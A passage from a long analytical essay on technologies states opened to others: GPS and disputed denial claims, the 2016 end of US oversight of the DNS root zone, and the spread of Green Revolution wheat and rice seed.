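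In *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a *South China Morning Post* article, Chan quotes an unnamed retired Chinese officer on China's missile tests near Taiwan in 1996. The officer said the first of three missiles hit its target, but then "we lost track of the second and the third". He blamed the Americans for disrupting GPS and said the humiliation led China to build its own global system. Chan presents this as the first time a senior military official had said so.

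Later versions are more confident but add no evidence. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, attributes the accusation to "China" in *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"*. The South China Morning Post itself was more careful in *Was China's military modernisation driven by its 'humiliation' in 1996?* (2021), which says "there were suggestions" of the disruption.

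The details are doubtful. Chan's article ties the 1996 crisis to a proposal for "state-to-state" relations that Taiwan's president made only in 1999. Losing track of a missile also doesn't show that the missile lost GPS, because a failed radar or radio link would look much the same from the ground. In 1996 the Pentagon was still developing its method of denying GPS to one region, and altering the satellites' signals would have affected receivers far beyond the Strait. An American ship could have carried a jammer, but neither newspaper article offers evidence that one did.

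The incident cannot have started the Chinese programme, because work on the first BeiDou system began in 1994. That system covered only the region around China, and its users had to send a signal back to the satellites, which could give away their position. A scare in 1996 might have helped persuade Beijing to build the later global version, which it completed in 2020. There is better evidence for a general fear of losing GPS than for the incident itself, since Chan notes that Chinese officers had said on various occasions that Washington could deny them access.

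The evidence for India's story is weaker. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) states as fact that the United States denied India GPS access during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, and that this led to NavIC, India's regional system. But it describes the access as a way to find Pakistani troops, which GPS cannot do, because a receiver computes only its own position. If the United States did refuse something, it may have been satellite photographs or the encrypted military signal.

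Ajey Lele (2016), a researcher at an Indian defence institute, told a reader who asked about the episode that he knew of no official public information about a denial, only a few references in the media. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites a 2014 *Times of India* article, published fifteen years after the war, which says the United States "reportedly" withheld satellite information.

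Indian pilots evidently had a working civilian GPS signal during the war. *Air War at the Top of the World*, by the military analyst Ben Lambeth (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012), describes MiG-21 crews bombing at night with stopwatches and GPS receivers. It credits much of the air force's improvement during the war to GPS-aided bombing from safer heights. This rules out a complete cut-off, but not a brief or local one. NavIC's timeline doesn't suggest urgency either, since the government approved the system in 2006 and the first satellite launched in 2013.

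Neither story establishes that the United States ever withdrew GPS from a country that relied on it. This does little to weaken the argument about dependence, because a government has reason to build its own system as insurance if it believes a cut-off is possible. The US government had said openly that it was developing ways to deny GPS to enemies.

A national system built as insurance against losing access to GPS can also be poor value for money. ThePrint reported that a minister told India's parliament only four of the 11 satellites in NavIC, the country's own system, could provide positioning. A receiver needs at least four to fix its position, so that leaves no spare. India's space agency has also confirmed that an atomic clock failed on one of the first-generation satellites.

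### A promise built into the hardware

In September 2007 the White House announced that President Bush had accepted a Pentagon recommendation to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without Selective Availability, the feature that deliberately added error to civilian signals. The feature had been off for seven years, so removing it did not make receivers more accurate. The purpose was to reassure users. A president could quickly reverse a promise not to use the feature, but restoring it would mean redesigning satellites and waiting years to launch them.

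The 2007 announcement that GPS III would lack the ability to degrade its signal probably changed few minds abroad. Brookings had already written this in 2002, and Europe had been working on Galileo since 1999.

The decision also removed only one of the ways the United States could withhold GPS. American forces could still jam the civilian signals over a war zone or switch a satellite off, and they still controlled the orbit and clock data that the satellites broadcast. The decision therefore lowered *q* slightly for a country worried about a worldwide return of the error, but barely changed it for a country that expected to be inside the war zone.

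### Why the United States never charged

The same reasoning helps to explain why proposals for user fees failed. If a country's users would pay a total of *F* a year for GPS, a system of its own saves them that money as well, and it is worth building if

*qL* + *F* > *C*.

If the illustrative country instead puts the chance of a cut-off at 0.6%, its expected loss is €300 million a year, less than the €500 million cost of its own system, so it stays with free GPS. A fee of more than €200 million a year would make its own system cheaper. The 1995 RAND study had warned that charging for GPS could push countries to build their own systems, and Weeden thinks the same worry largely explains why charging never gained support in Washington.

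The 2004 agreement and policy committed the US government to a free service, despite renewed interest at the Pentagon in charging fees. By then a fee would have been even harder to sustain, because Galileo would also offer an open signal. Weeden notes that schemes to recover the Pentagon's costs still resurface.

Free GPS also limited what its rivals could charge. The private consortium meant to help finance Galileo fell apart in 2007, and the EU paid for the system with public money. *Report of the 30th National Space-based PNT Advisory Board Meeting* (Allen, 2024) says that the American decision to offer the signal for free set a precedent that other providers now follow. India has invited its South Asian neighbours, including Pakistan, to use NavIC, but reserves an encrypted service for users it authorises.

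### Better service in a crowded band

The duplication has benefited ordinary users. Weeden counts more than two dozen compatible civilian signals, and many smartphones use GPS, Galileo, BeiDou and the Russian GLONASS together. With more satellites in view, a phone finds its position faster and more accurately, including on streets where buildings block much of the sky. If one system fails, a receiver can detect the fault by comparing its signals with those of the other systems, and rely on those instead. No single owner can now deprive the world of satellite navigation by turning off its satellites.

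The operators of satellite navigation systems put many of their civilian signals in or near one frequency band, centred on 1,575.42 MHz, and gave them similar shapes so that they would be easy to use together. They moved their military signals elsewhere. This makes it easier to jam every civilian system at once without affecting the military ones. Weeden wrote in 2025 that the operators had not yet added encryption or other protection against false signals to their civilian services, though the United States and the EU planned to.

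Owning a satellite navigation system protects a country from losing service if a foreign government withdraws access, but it does not protect the country's civilians from a jammer across the border. Only the encrypted signals offer much protection against jamming, and each system's owner decides who receives them.

The United States may have lost its lead. In July 2024 Thad Allen, a retired Coast Guard admiral who chaired the government's advisory board on satellite navigation, warned that GPS had fallen behind Galileo and BeiDou and was more vulnerable to jamming and spoofing than systems with more robust signals. He blamed divided responsibility and low political priority, and described BeiDou as an instrument of Chinese soft power. At the end of the year Bradford Parkinson, who had led the original GPS programme, asked in a presentation to the PNT Advisory Board (2024) whether GPS had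 slipped from gold standard to bronze. He also said that better antennas could shrink the area a jammer affects by a factor of up to 100,000. Allen's board saw no clear justification for the American export rules that restrict access to such antennas.

The board exists to press for better navigation services, and Allen called its comparison of the systems a work in progress. The board still recommended that federal agencies buy receivers that use Galileo as well as GPS.

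## The Internet: open protocols and the end of US oversight of domain names

Europe, China and India could reduce their dependence on the United States by launching their own navigation satellites. Building a separate Internet works poorly, because a network not connected to the existing one would cut its users off from most of the people they wanted to reach. Foreign governments that disliked the American role therefore pressed to change who oversaw the existing network.

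The dispute over US oversight concerned a small part of the Internet. Researchers had been publishing the rules its computers use to exchange data since the network's early years, and anyone could use those rules without US permission. But a US government contract gave Washington final approval over changes to the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. The government let that contract expire on 1 October 2016.

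### How a Defense Department network spread abroad

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for ARPANET, a network that connected computers at American universities and research contractors. It carried its first message on 29 October 1969. According to an anniversary press release from ICANN (2026), researchers in Los Angeles tried to send the command LOGIN to a computer at the Stanford Research Institute, but the Stanford computer crashed after receiving two letters.

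ARPA was soon also paying for experimental radio and satellite networks, which worked too differently from ARPANET to exchange data with it. Two engineers, Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn, published a solution in 1974 that developed into a pair of protocols called TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) sends data in packets, each labelled with the numerical address of its destination. Computers at the junctions between networks pass each packet a step closer to that address. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs only on the machines at the two ends, where it numbers the data, detects when some is missing and resends it. The networks in between do not have to be reliable or similar to each other, so the owner of almost any network could join by installing the software and finding a neighbouring operator willing to carry its packets.

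The researchers published their specifications in notes called Requests for Comments, which anyone could copy and use without paying royalties. ARPA also paid the University of California, Berkeley, to build TCP/IP into its version of the Unix operating system, which the university distributed from 1983. A computer science department in Tokyo or Stockholm could get working code as well as the specifications.

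ARPANET reached Norway and then London in 1973. The Norwegian link existed because a station near Oslo recorded seismic waves from Soviet nuclear tests, and the Defense Department already had a line that brought the data to the United States. The department kept part of the network for itself, moving its operational sites to a separate network, MILNET, in 1983. Cerf has also said that in the 1970s he worked with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, on a secure version of the Internet that he could not share with colleagues because the cryptography was classified.

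The US government had no plan to make TCP/IP a world standard, though it later had one for GPS. From 1990 it required federal agencies to buy equipment that followed a rival set of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which international standards bodies had designed and European governments favoured. OSI had collapsed by the mid-1990s, according to *NANOG 68* (Huston, 2016), a set of notes on the engineer Scott Bradner's history of Internet numbering and naming. TCP/IP already worked, cost little and connected its users to a growing number of other people.

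The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research, built a faster network in the mid-1980s to link universities to supercomputers. This network, NSFNET, became the backbone of the Internet, but because it was publicly funded, NSF allowed only traffic that supported research and education. The protocols were free, so companies could build their own networks for other traffic, and by 1991 several commercial providers had connected their long-distance networks to each other. Congress loosened the rules on NSF in 1992. In April 1995 NSF shut down its backbone and left the traffic to private companies.

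NSF could set conditions for using its cables, but it had no such control over the protocols. Chinese scientists asked NSF for a connection in 1992 and, by the Chinese account, learned that connecting them was politically difficult because US government agencies were on the network. They got a full connection in April 1994, but nobody could have stopped them from running TCP/IP between their own institutes in Beijing before then.

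### Why no one can recall a published protocol

Each connected machine runs its own copy of the TCP/IP software. If the US government had withdrawn the specifications in 1995, every copy would have gone on working, and engineers abroad would have kept writing new implementations.

Replacing a protocol is nearly as hard. The Defense Department managed it once, when it ordered all the computers on ARPANET to change from an older protocol to TCP/IP by 1 January 1983. It could enforce the order because it ran the network, which was still small. In 1995 engineers published IPv6, a new version of the Internet Protocol, mainly because the existing version had too few addresses. Three decades later much of the world's traffic still uses the older version. A network that dropped it early would be cut off from those that had not adopted IPv6.

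This dependence on other users also makes the Internet more valuable as it grows. Among *n* networks there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that can exchange data, and one more network adds *n* new pairs. When NSF shut down its backbone, the Internet had roughly 50,000 networks, about 29,000 of them in the United States. American networks by themselves formed

29,000 × 28,999 / 2 ≈ 420 million pairs.

The 21,000 foreign networks added

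29,000 × 21,000 ≈ 609 million pairs

with an American network at one end. Most of these pairs probably never exchanged a message, so the count exaggerates the value of growth. Still, each foreign university that joined gave Americans someone new to reach, and it usually paid for its own computers. An extra GPS receiver in Norway does nothing comparable for a driver in Ohio.

### How a change to the root zone worked

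The Internet's naming system is more centralised than its protocols. When someone types a name ending in .fr, a computer called a resolver, usually run by the person's Internet provider, has to find the matching numerical address. If it has no record of where the .fr servers are, it queries a root server, which looks them up in the root zone. The resolver can store the root server's answer for up to two days. It then queries the .fr servers about the rest of the name.

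Before October 2016, suppose that the French operator of .fr wanted to replace one of its servers. The change took four steps:

1. The operator sent the new server's details to ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates domain names.
2. ICANN checked that the request came from the authorised operator and met the technical requirements.
3. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, verified that ICANN had followed its procedures and authorised the change.
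4. Verisign, the American company that also runs .com, edited the root zone and published it for the root servers to copy.

Since then, requests have gone straight to Verisign after ICANN's check. NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) describes this as the only technical change to operations. ICANN and Verisign tested it for 90 days by running a parallel system without the government's step. ICANN also moved the checking to a new affiliate that works under contract to it. These functions are named after an older body, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), so officials called the handover the IANA stewardship transition.

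*The Future of Internet Governance*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service report, says NTIA had the authority to refuse a change but never used it. That record supports the agency's description of its role as "largely clerical", but a government with a veto can get its way without using it. In 2005, after receiving thousands of complaints from conservative groups, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay approving .xxx, a domain for pornography. Other governments also objected. ICANN rejected the proposal in 2006, before NTIA would have had to refuse it, and did not approve the domain until 2011.

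The Congressional Research Service thought the contract mattered most as a safeguard, because it would let the US government step in if ICANN went bankrupt or one group took control of it. Foreign governments had no equivalent role, though they could advise ICANN through its Governmental Advisory Committee.

### The promise of 1998

Until the late 1990s, Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept the Internet's lists of names and numbers under contracts with the Defense Department. This worked well enough while the network belonged to researchers. Then companies began to compete for new top-level domains, and one of them sued Postel, claiming that he had promised it .web. Huston writes that Postel's institute would not back him, and that this persuaded Postel that an institution should take over the work.

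In January 1998 Postel redirected root servers to take the root zone from his own machine. He backed down after heated exchanges with the US government and a threat to involve the FBI. The episode suggests how informal the arrangement was, since an engineer could move the centre of the naming system by asking the server operators, and the government reversed the change mainly by pressuring him.

President Clinton had already directed the Commerce Department in July 1997 to privatise the naming system. A June 1998 policy statement, known as the White Paper, said that a new private non-profit should run the system and that the government's oversight should end by 30 September 2000. ICANN's board first met in October 1998, days after Postel's death.

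The Clinton administration was determined to keep the domain name system away from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency in which governments set rules for telephone networks. Huston suspects that part of this hostility came from the American telephone company AT&T, which lobbied for years against the ITU's rules for sharing revenue from international calls. Under those rules, American carriers paid billions of dollars to foreign ones. The administration also generally preferred private management of online commerce.

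The deadline of 2000 passed. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in many of these disputes and wrote a history of the end of American control, *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), blames both ICANN's early conduct and Washington's reluctance to give up control. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, he describes how ICANN delayed the public election of board members for years, reduced the number of elected seats, isolated the critics who won them and then abolished the elections. Few people trusted ICANN to govern itself, so the US government kept its contract with the organization.

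The US role was supposed to be temporary, but in June 2005 the Bush administration announced that the United States would keep authorising changes to the root zone, with no end date. Other governments were discussing that role at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Many of them wanted an intergovernmental body in charge, and shortly before the Tunis meeting the European Union also proposed a larger role for governments. The United States refused, and the summit left the contract unchanged. It did create an annual forum to discuss Internet policy, but the forum could not make binding decisions.

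They objected partly because American officials told other governments that states should not run the Internet's naming system, while the United States itself had a special power over it. Huston notes that their complaints may have hardened opinion in Washington. If foreigners were so sure that the United States benefited from its position, Americans could reasonably wonder whether to give it up.

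### From Dubai and Snowden to the announcement of March 2014

At an ITU conference in Dubai in December 2012, 89 countries supported a resolution to expand the agency's authority over Internet matters, and the United States was in the minority. Mueller told Hendrix that other governments used the conference to attack the contradiction in the American position. In Mueller's account, this convinced the Obama administration that it should finally do what the White Paper had promised.

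Six months later, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting foreigners' communications from American Internet companies and from cables. This surveillance did not involve the root zone, which is a list of top-level domains and contains no email. Mueller agrees that American control of ICANN and the NSA's programme did not intersect, but he considers it fair enough that people linked them politically, since both raised the question of whether the United States could be a neutral steward of the network.

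In October 2013 the heads of the main technical organisations, including ICANN, called for faster globalisation of ICANN's functions. Brazil, whose president the NSA had targeted, planned an international conference for April 2014.

On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to give up its oversight role and asked ICANN to organise a plan. The plan needed broad support, and it had to keep the naming system secure and open and meet the needs of the organisations that relied on ICANN's services. It also had to strengthen "multistakeholder" governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments all take part. NTIA said it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental body.

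Under that condition, American oversight would end, but the governments that had complained about it would not take it over.

### What replaced the government's contract

The planners' main problem was how to hold ICANN to account without the Commerce Department's oversight. One working group debated whether to create an outside organisation with the power to award the contract for the naming work, or to let ICANN oversee the work itself. It compromised by leaving ICANN in charge but moving the work to an affiliate that the community could separate from ICANN. The new bylaws require ICANN to convene a review of the affiliate's naming work at least every five years, as ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* explains.

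The planners also created an Empowered Community, a legal association made up of groups within ICANN, including those that represent domain businesses, individual users and governments. It received seven powers over the board:

- reject budgets and strategic or operating plans
- reject changes to ordinary bylaws
- approve changes to fundamental bylaws or the articles of incorporation, and any sale of most of ICANN's assets
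- remove an individual director
- remove the entire board
- start an independent review with a binding result
- reject board decisions on reviews of the IANA work, including a decision about separating the affiliate

The Congressional Research Service also lists a right to inspect ICANN's books. Lawrence Strickling, who ran NTIA, pointed out to a Senate subcommittee that these powers went beyond any the US government had under its contract. The government could not reject ICANN's budget or dismiss a director (Strickling, 2016, *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom*).

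The role of governments changed little. Government officials still could not serve as voting directors of ICANN, and its board could still reject advice from the governments' committee. Rejecting advice now took 60% of the board's votes, up from half, but only if no government had formally objected to that advice. The United States could therefore keep the higher threshold from applying by objecting. The committee could join other groups in using the community powers, but it could not use them alone or take part when the dispute was about its own advice.

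### The fight in Congress and the courts

Many Republicans in Congress thought that Washington should keep its oversight of domain names. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the September 2016 hearing at which Strickling testified, warned that Russia and China would gain influence and censor the Internet. Stephen Miller, then an adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, said in a statement quoted in CircleID's *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?* that Internet freedom, once lost, could not be restored.

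Opponents had some success in Congress, which barred NTIA from spending money to relinquish its role in fiscal years 2015 and 2016. The House also voted 378 to 25 for a bill requiring NTIA to send Congress the plan and wait 30 legislative days, but it did not become law. The contract was due to expire in September 2015, but NTIA extended it by a year because the planners were not ready. The 2016 spending ban did not cover fiscal year 2017, which began on 1 October 2016. Cruz and his allies tried and failed to add a new ban to that autumn's temporary budget.

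Strickling answered that nobody had described a plausible way for the transition to let foreign governments censor the Internet. NTIA's contract covered technical record-keeping, and China had built its censorship system while the contract was in force. Strickling also claimed that extending the contract could encourage authoritarian governments and endanger Internet freedom. He could call the role clerical and still warn of serious consequences from keeping it, because the danger he described came from how other governments viewed the contract rather than from what NTIA did under it.

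Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued two days before the contract ran out, arguing among other things that the administration was giving away government property without congressional approval. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded earlier that month that the root zone file was unlikely to be government property. A federal judge in Texas rejected the challenge on the Friday afternoon, and the contract expired at midnight, according to Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector*.

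### Why Washington let the contract lapse

Strickling presented the transition as the end of a process that administrations of both parties had supported since 1997. Documents from the time support his account of the original intention. But the government had missed its deadline by 16 years, renewed the contract several times and declared in 2005 that it would keep its role. In 2012 it signed a contract that it could extend until 2019. The original promise gave the Obama administration a respectable reason to act and a model to follow, but did not require it to do so in 2014.

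The Snowden leaks fit the timing better. Huston thinks the US government may have decided after them that its special position was no longer worth the diplomatic friction, though he offers this only as one possible explanation. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, a summary of Mueller's book, also describes the decision as a response to intense international pressure, due in part to doubts about American neutrality after Snowden. Strickling did not mention Snowden in his testimony, but an official trying to win over sceptical senators had little reason to. However, by Mueller's own chronology, the administration had begun to change its mind after Dubai, before the leaks. The concession also did nothing about the spying, which counts against the idea that it was meant to restore trust.

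The wish to keep governments, and the ITU in particular, out of the naming system explains the terms of the transition better than the other motives. Washington had taken that position in 1998 and made it a condition of the transition in 2014. NTIA said that its role irritated foreign governments and helped those who wanted a UN body to take over. Strickling told the senators that he had never expected to persuade authoritarian states. He was trying to persuade the countries in between, and almost 30 of the 89 that had opposed the United States in Dubai later joined the governments' consensus in favour of moving the transition forward. He had an interest in crediting the policy, and some of the 30 might have changed their position anyway, but the figure is at least consistent with the strategy having worked.

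The strategy was attractive because the United States would lose little in practice. NTIA had never formally used the power it was giving up, and ordinary users would not notice the difference. If the contract had let Washington read traffic or close foreign websites, the Pentagon and the NSA would surely have resisted harder. The government would have lost just as little by giving up the contract in 2005, but doing so became worthwhile only when keeping it seemed likely to strengthen the case for the ITU.

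### What stayed under American jurisdiction

ICANN remains a California corporation with its principal office in Los Angeles County. Its board cannot move that office if the community objects, and changing the articles of incorporation requires 75% support in the Empowered Community. The planners had a practical reason to keep ICANN in California, because they relied on the state's law to make the community's powers enforceable in court. ICANN therefore remains subject to American law, including competition law and economic sanctions. The US government also obtained written confirmation that nobody could change .gov or .mil without its approval.

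Under that jurisdiction, American judges had already decided whether Iran would keep its domain, .ir. Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran asked US courts to make ICANN hand the domain over to them. In August 2016, a few weeks before the transition, a federal appeals court refused, partly because the transfer could harm the many other people who relied on the naming system. The US government had sided with ICANN.

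US state officials also have influence over ICANN. In 2020 California's attorney general urged it to block the sale of the non-profit registry behind .org to a private equity firm, and it did. Mueller counts the affair among the problems that remained after ICANN's independence, because it exposed weaknesses in ICANN's accountability and the influence of its American location.

The US government has much more direct control over individual websites than over the root. Verisign, which runs .com, is based in Virginia, and a US court can order it to redirect any .com name in the world. In June 2021 the Justice Department seized 33 websites linked to Iranian state media, including the broadcaster Press TV's presstv.com. Press TV stayed online at an address under .ir, which Iranians operate.

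The 2016 transition did not affect surveillance. The NSA could still use American law to obtain foreigners' messages from companies such as Google and Microsoft, which held far more information about foreigners than ICANN did.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why such companies matter to states. Global networks tend to develop hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where many others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny an adversary access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs domestic laws and agencies that allow it to do these things.

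Farrell and Newman's main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT data after the September 2001 attacks to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. They found that the United States had used its position on the Internet extensively for surveillance but much less to cut countries off. It had the agencies and legal powers to spy on foreign users, while its policy had long favoured an open network.

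The root zone would be an awkward chokepoint to use, even though it looks like an ideal one. If someone deleted .ru, the addresses of the .ru servers cached by resolvers around the world would expire within about two days, and names ending in .ru would stop working for those resolvers' users. The Russian machines would stay connected, and Russian companies with .com addresses would still be reachable. Russian providers could load an old copy of the root zone and carry on. The deletion would most affect people outside Russia trying to reach Russian sites. Other governments would also see that their own domains were at risk and might set up alternative roots, so using the chokepoint once would probably weaken it.

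### Ukraine's request to remove Russian domains

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, asked ICANN to revoke .ru, .рф and .su, temporarily or permanently. He also asked it to help revoke the security certificates of websites under those domains and to shut down root servers in Russia. Ukraine separately asked RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam-based body that allocates Internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their addresses, according to CircleID's *Ukrainian Representatives to ICANN Ask for Russia's Domain to Be Revoked*.

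ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied on 2 March, expressing concern for Ukrainians but turning the requests down (Marby, 2022). Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* quotes him as saying that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and warning that unilateral action would have devastating and permanent effects. He explained that, for national domains, ICANN mostly validates requests from authorised people in the country concerned, and that it could not act on one country's request about another's domain. RIPE NCC also declared itself neutral.

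Mueller sees the refusal as evidence that independence worked. His research group, the Internet Governance Project, credits the private model with protecting the Internet's registries from struggles between states (*New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, 2025). ICANN did follow its rules under great moral pressure, and a body under contract to the US government would have found it harder to appear neutral while Washington was arming one side of the war.

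But Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, and the United States did not back its request. In April 2022 the US Treasury issued a licence that exempted many Internet services, including domain registration, from its sanctions on Russia. The result might well have been the same under the old system, since nobody in Russia would have asked for the deletion and NTIA had never initiated changes itself. The case is good evidence that ICANN will refuse a foreign government, but it is little guide to what ICANN would do if an American court or the Treasury gave it an order.

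American and European companies did restrict Russia's access in the weeks that followed. Two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, disconnected Russian customers. Some companies that issue security certificates stopped serving Russian sites, and the Russian government set up its own issuer. Businesses that had their own reasons to leave Russia, or had to comply with sanctions, thus gave Ukraine part of what it wanted.

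The US government still runs three of the 13 root servers, through NASA, the Defense Department and an Army laboratory. In 2026 ICANN was considering a plan that would let a council revoke an operator's status. The CircleID commentary on ICANN's "demise" predicted a clash with the Trump administration, and doubted that the administration would accept a proposed rule against publishing an altered root zone if it wanted to use one in a military operation. This is a critic's warning, since the author has worked within ICANN's system for over 25 years and now considers it captured and broken. If a government operator did publish an altered root zone, resolvers could still get the ordinary one from the other servers, three of which have operators based in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

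## The Green Revolution: high-yielding seed given to other countries

The wheat and rice of the Green Revolution transformed Asian farming in the 1960s. Two private American foundations organised most of the breeding, in partnership with the governments of poorer countries. The US government built GPS and paid for the early Internet, but it did not start the Green Revolution. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began a joint crop programme in 1943. Its wheat and maize work later became the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT, from its Spanish name). In 1960 the Rockefeller and Ford foundations and the Philippine government set up the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) near Manila.

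The US government spent money alongside this work, and much more after it. Its breeders supplied a crucial parent for the Mexican wheat. In the 1960s the US Agency for International Development (AID) lent Asian governments money for fertiliser, and President Lyndon Johnson used shipments of surplus grain to press India to change its farm policy.

This history makes the Green Revolution a weaker precedent for a state opening its own technology. The US government did not own the new wheat, so it never had to decide whether to release it, and sharing the seed did not weaken the US armed forces. The case is better evidence of what a government will do to spread a useful technology that others created, and of what it demands in return.

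### How a Japanese wheat reached India and Pakistan

In 1935 Gonjiro Inazuka, a breeder at a public experiment station in northern Japan, produced a wheat variety called Norin 10. Its ancestors were a short Japanese wheat and two American ones that arrived in Japan around 1892. Norin 10 grew about 60 centimetres tall, while many other wheats grew to more than 150. It stayed upright even in heavily fertilised soil.

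A Japanese public body developed the short wheat Norin 10, and its seed left Japan while the country was under American occupation. S. Cecil Salmon, an agronomist at the US Department of Agriculture, came across the wheat in 1946 while working with General MacArthur's headquarters there. The Agricultural Research Service's *Fueling the Green Revolution* recounts that he collected seed of 16 strains for the department, which sent them to breeders around the United States. Orville Vogel, a federal breeder in Washington State, began crossing Norin 10 with American wheats in 1949. One result, Gaines, went to farmers in the Pacific Northwest in 1961.

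Norman Borlaug, an American who bred wheat for the Rockefeller programme in Mexico, had searched the US government's whole wheat collection for a short, strong plant and found none. In 1952 he wrote to Vogel, who sent him 60 seeds, according to AGDAILY's *The man who laid the foundation to launch the Green Revolution*. Borlaug's first crosses failed because the plants caught rust, a fungal disease, but his second attempt succeeded. He grew one generation a year in the irrigated desert of northern Mexico and another in the highlands near Mexico City, which halved the breeding time and produced plants that tolerated two very different climates and sets of diseases. By 1962 he had two short varieties ready for Mexican farmers.

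Wheat that grew well at both sites also did well in South Asia. M. S. Swaminathan, an Indian geneticist, tested a few dozen of Borlaug's seeds and invited him to India in 1963. India bought 18,000 tonnes of seed from Mexico in 1966. Pakistan bought about 42,000 tonnes in 1967, the largest seed purchase up to then. Pakistani farmers also received a variety called MexiPak. The Pakistani scientist Manzoor Bajwa had picked it out while training in Mexico, because its pale grain made good chapatis.

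The two governments paid for the seed but owed no royalties on the varieties, and they needed to buy only enough to get started. A farmer sows roughly 100 kilograms of wheat on a hectare, so 42,000 tonnes covers 420,000 hectares. If each hectare yields 2 tonnes and farmers keep the entire harvest for sowing, they have 840,000 tonnes, enough for 8.4 million hectares the next year, which is more than all the wheat land Pakistan had. People ate much of the harvest, but seed multiplied fast enough that nobody had to keep shipping it.

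### Why shorter plants yield more

Nitrogen fertiliser makes traditional wheat grow heavier heads on longer stems, until the plants topple over, or lodge, and much of the grain is lost. Norin 10 carries two genes that make it less sensitive to gibberellin, a hormone that lengthens stems. Its stems stay short and can hold up heavy heads, so farmers can apply much more fertiliser before the crop lodges. Short plants also put less of their growth into straw and more into grain.

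Peter Jennings, a breeder at IRRI, tested whether lodging, when plants fall over, was what held back tropical rice. He propped up tall plants with bamboo sticks and gave them fertiliser. They yielded about as much as sturdy varieties and responded well to nitrogen, while tall plants without sticks did worse when he fertilised them.

IRRI bred a rice short enough to stand without sticks. Its breeders crossed Peta, a tall rice of Indonesian origin, with Dee-geo-woo-gen, a short one from Taiwan, and released the result in 1966 as IR8. Gaud (1968), the head of AID, said in his speech *The Green Revolution* that IR8 ripened quickly enough for two and sometimes three crops a year. He claimed that in good conditions each planting yielded four to six times as much as most traditional varieties, but admitted that IR8 also cost four times as much to grow. Time's *Agronomy* reported that early plantings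 suffered from diseases and insects, and that the grains often broke during milling.

### Why Americans helped other countries grow food

Nick Cullather, a historian at Indiana University, argues in *The Hungry World* (2010) that the Green Revolution's main purpose was to stop communism from spreading through rural Asia. After Mao's victory in China in 1949, American officials came to see hungry peasants as likely revolutionaries. *Where Hunger Goes*, a review of the book in The Nation, quotes the aid experts' slogan: "Where hunger goes, Communism follows." *Roundtable Review* (Simpson, Foster and colleagues, 2011), a set of essays about the book, adds that every National Security Council paper on the subject from 1954 to 1960 described a development race between democratic India and communist China.

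Fear of communism explains Washington's later spending in Asia much better than it explains the breeding of the seed. The Mexican programme began while the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies. Cullather himself writes that Americans had largely set their agenda for postwar development before anyone defined the strategic problems it was meant to solve.

Unger (2011), in *Towards global equilibrium*, rejects the idea that the foundations simply served American strategy in India. She attributes their work to a mixture of philanthropy, institutional ambition and trust in science. Perkins, in *The Green Revolution, Energy, and Philanthropy*, argues that the foundations' leaders had helped to design Cold War strategy and saw their farm programmes as part of it. Dean Rusk, for example, ran the Rockefeller Foundation for most of the 1950s before becoming secretary of state. The government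 hardly needed to give such people instructions, so Unger can be right that the foundations made their own decisions, even if their goals differed little from the government's.

Perkins points out that leaders of the countries that received the seed wanted to move workers from farms into industry, which required fewer farmers to feed more people. Their governments invested in research, irrigation and fertiliser themselves.

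Many of the people involved also wanted to end hunger. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, Borlaug (1970) reminded his audience that more than half the world was hungry. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, later said that the president's interest in India's food came from his hatred of poverty. Rostow was a loyal aide, but Johnson's domestic anti-poverty programmes make the claim believable.

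American aid both helped and threatened the country's farm interests. Under a 1954 law, Public Law 480, Washington sold surplus crops to poorer countries on easy terms, which supported prices at home and saved storage costs that had reached $1 million a day. AID's loans also paid for exports of American fertiliser. But if India grew more wheat, it would need less from the United States, and Cullather's reviewers report that American farmers resented the loss of food-aid sales in the 1970s. The wish to sell American products can explain the grain sales and the fertiliser loans, but it hardly explains why the United States shared the seed.

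### Johnson's short tether

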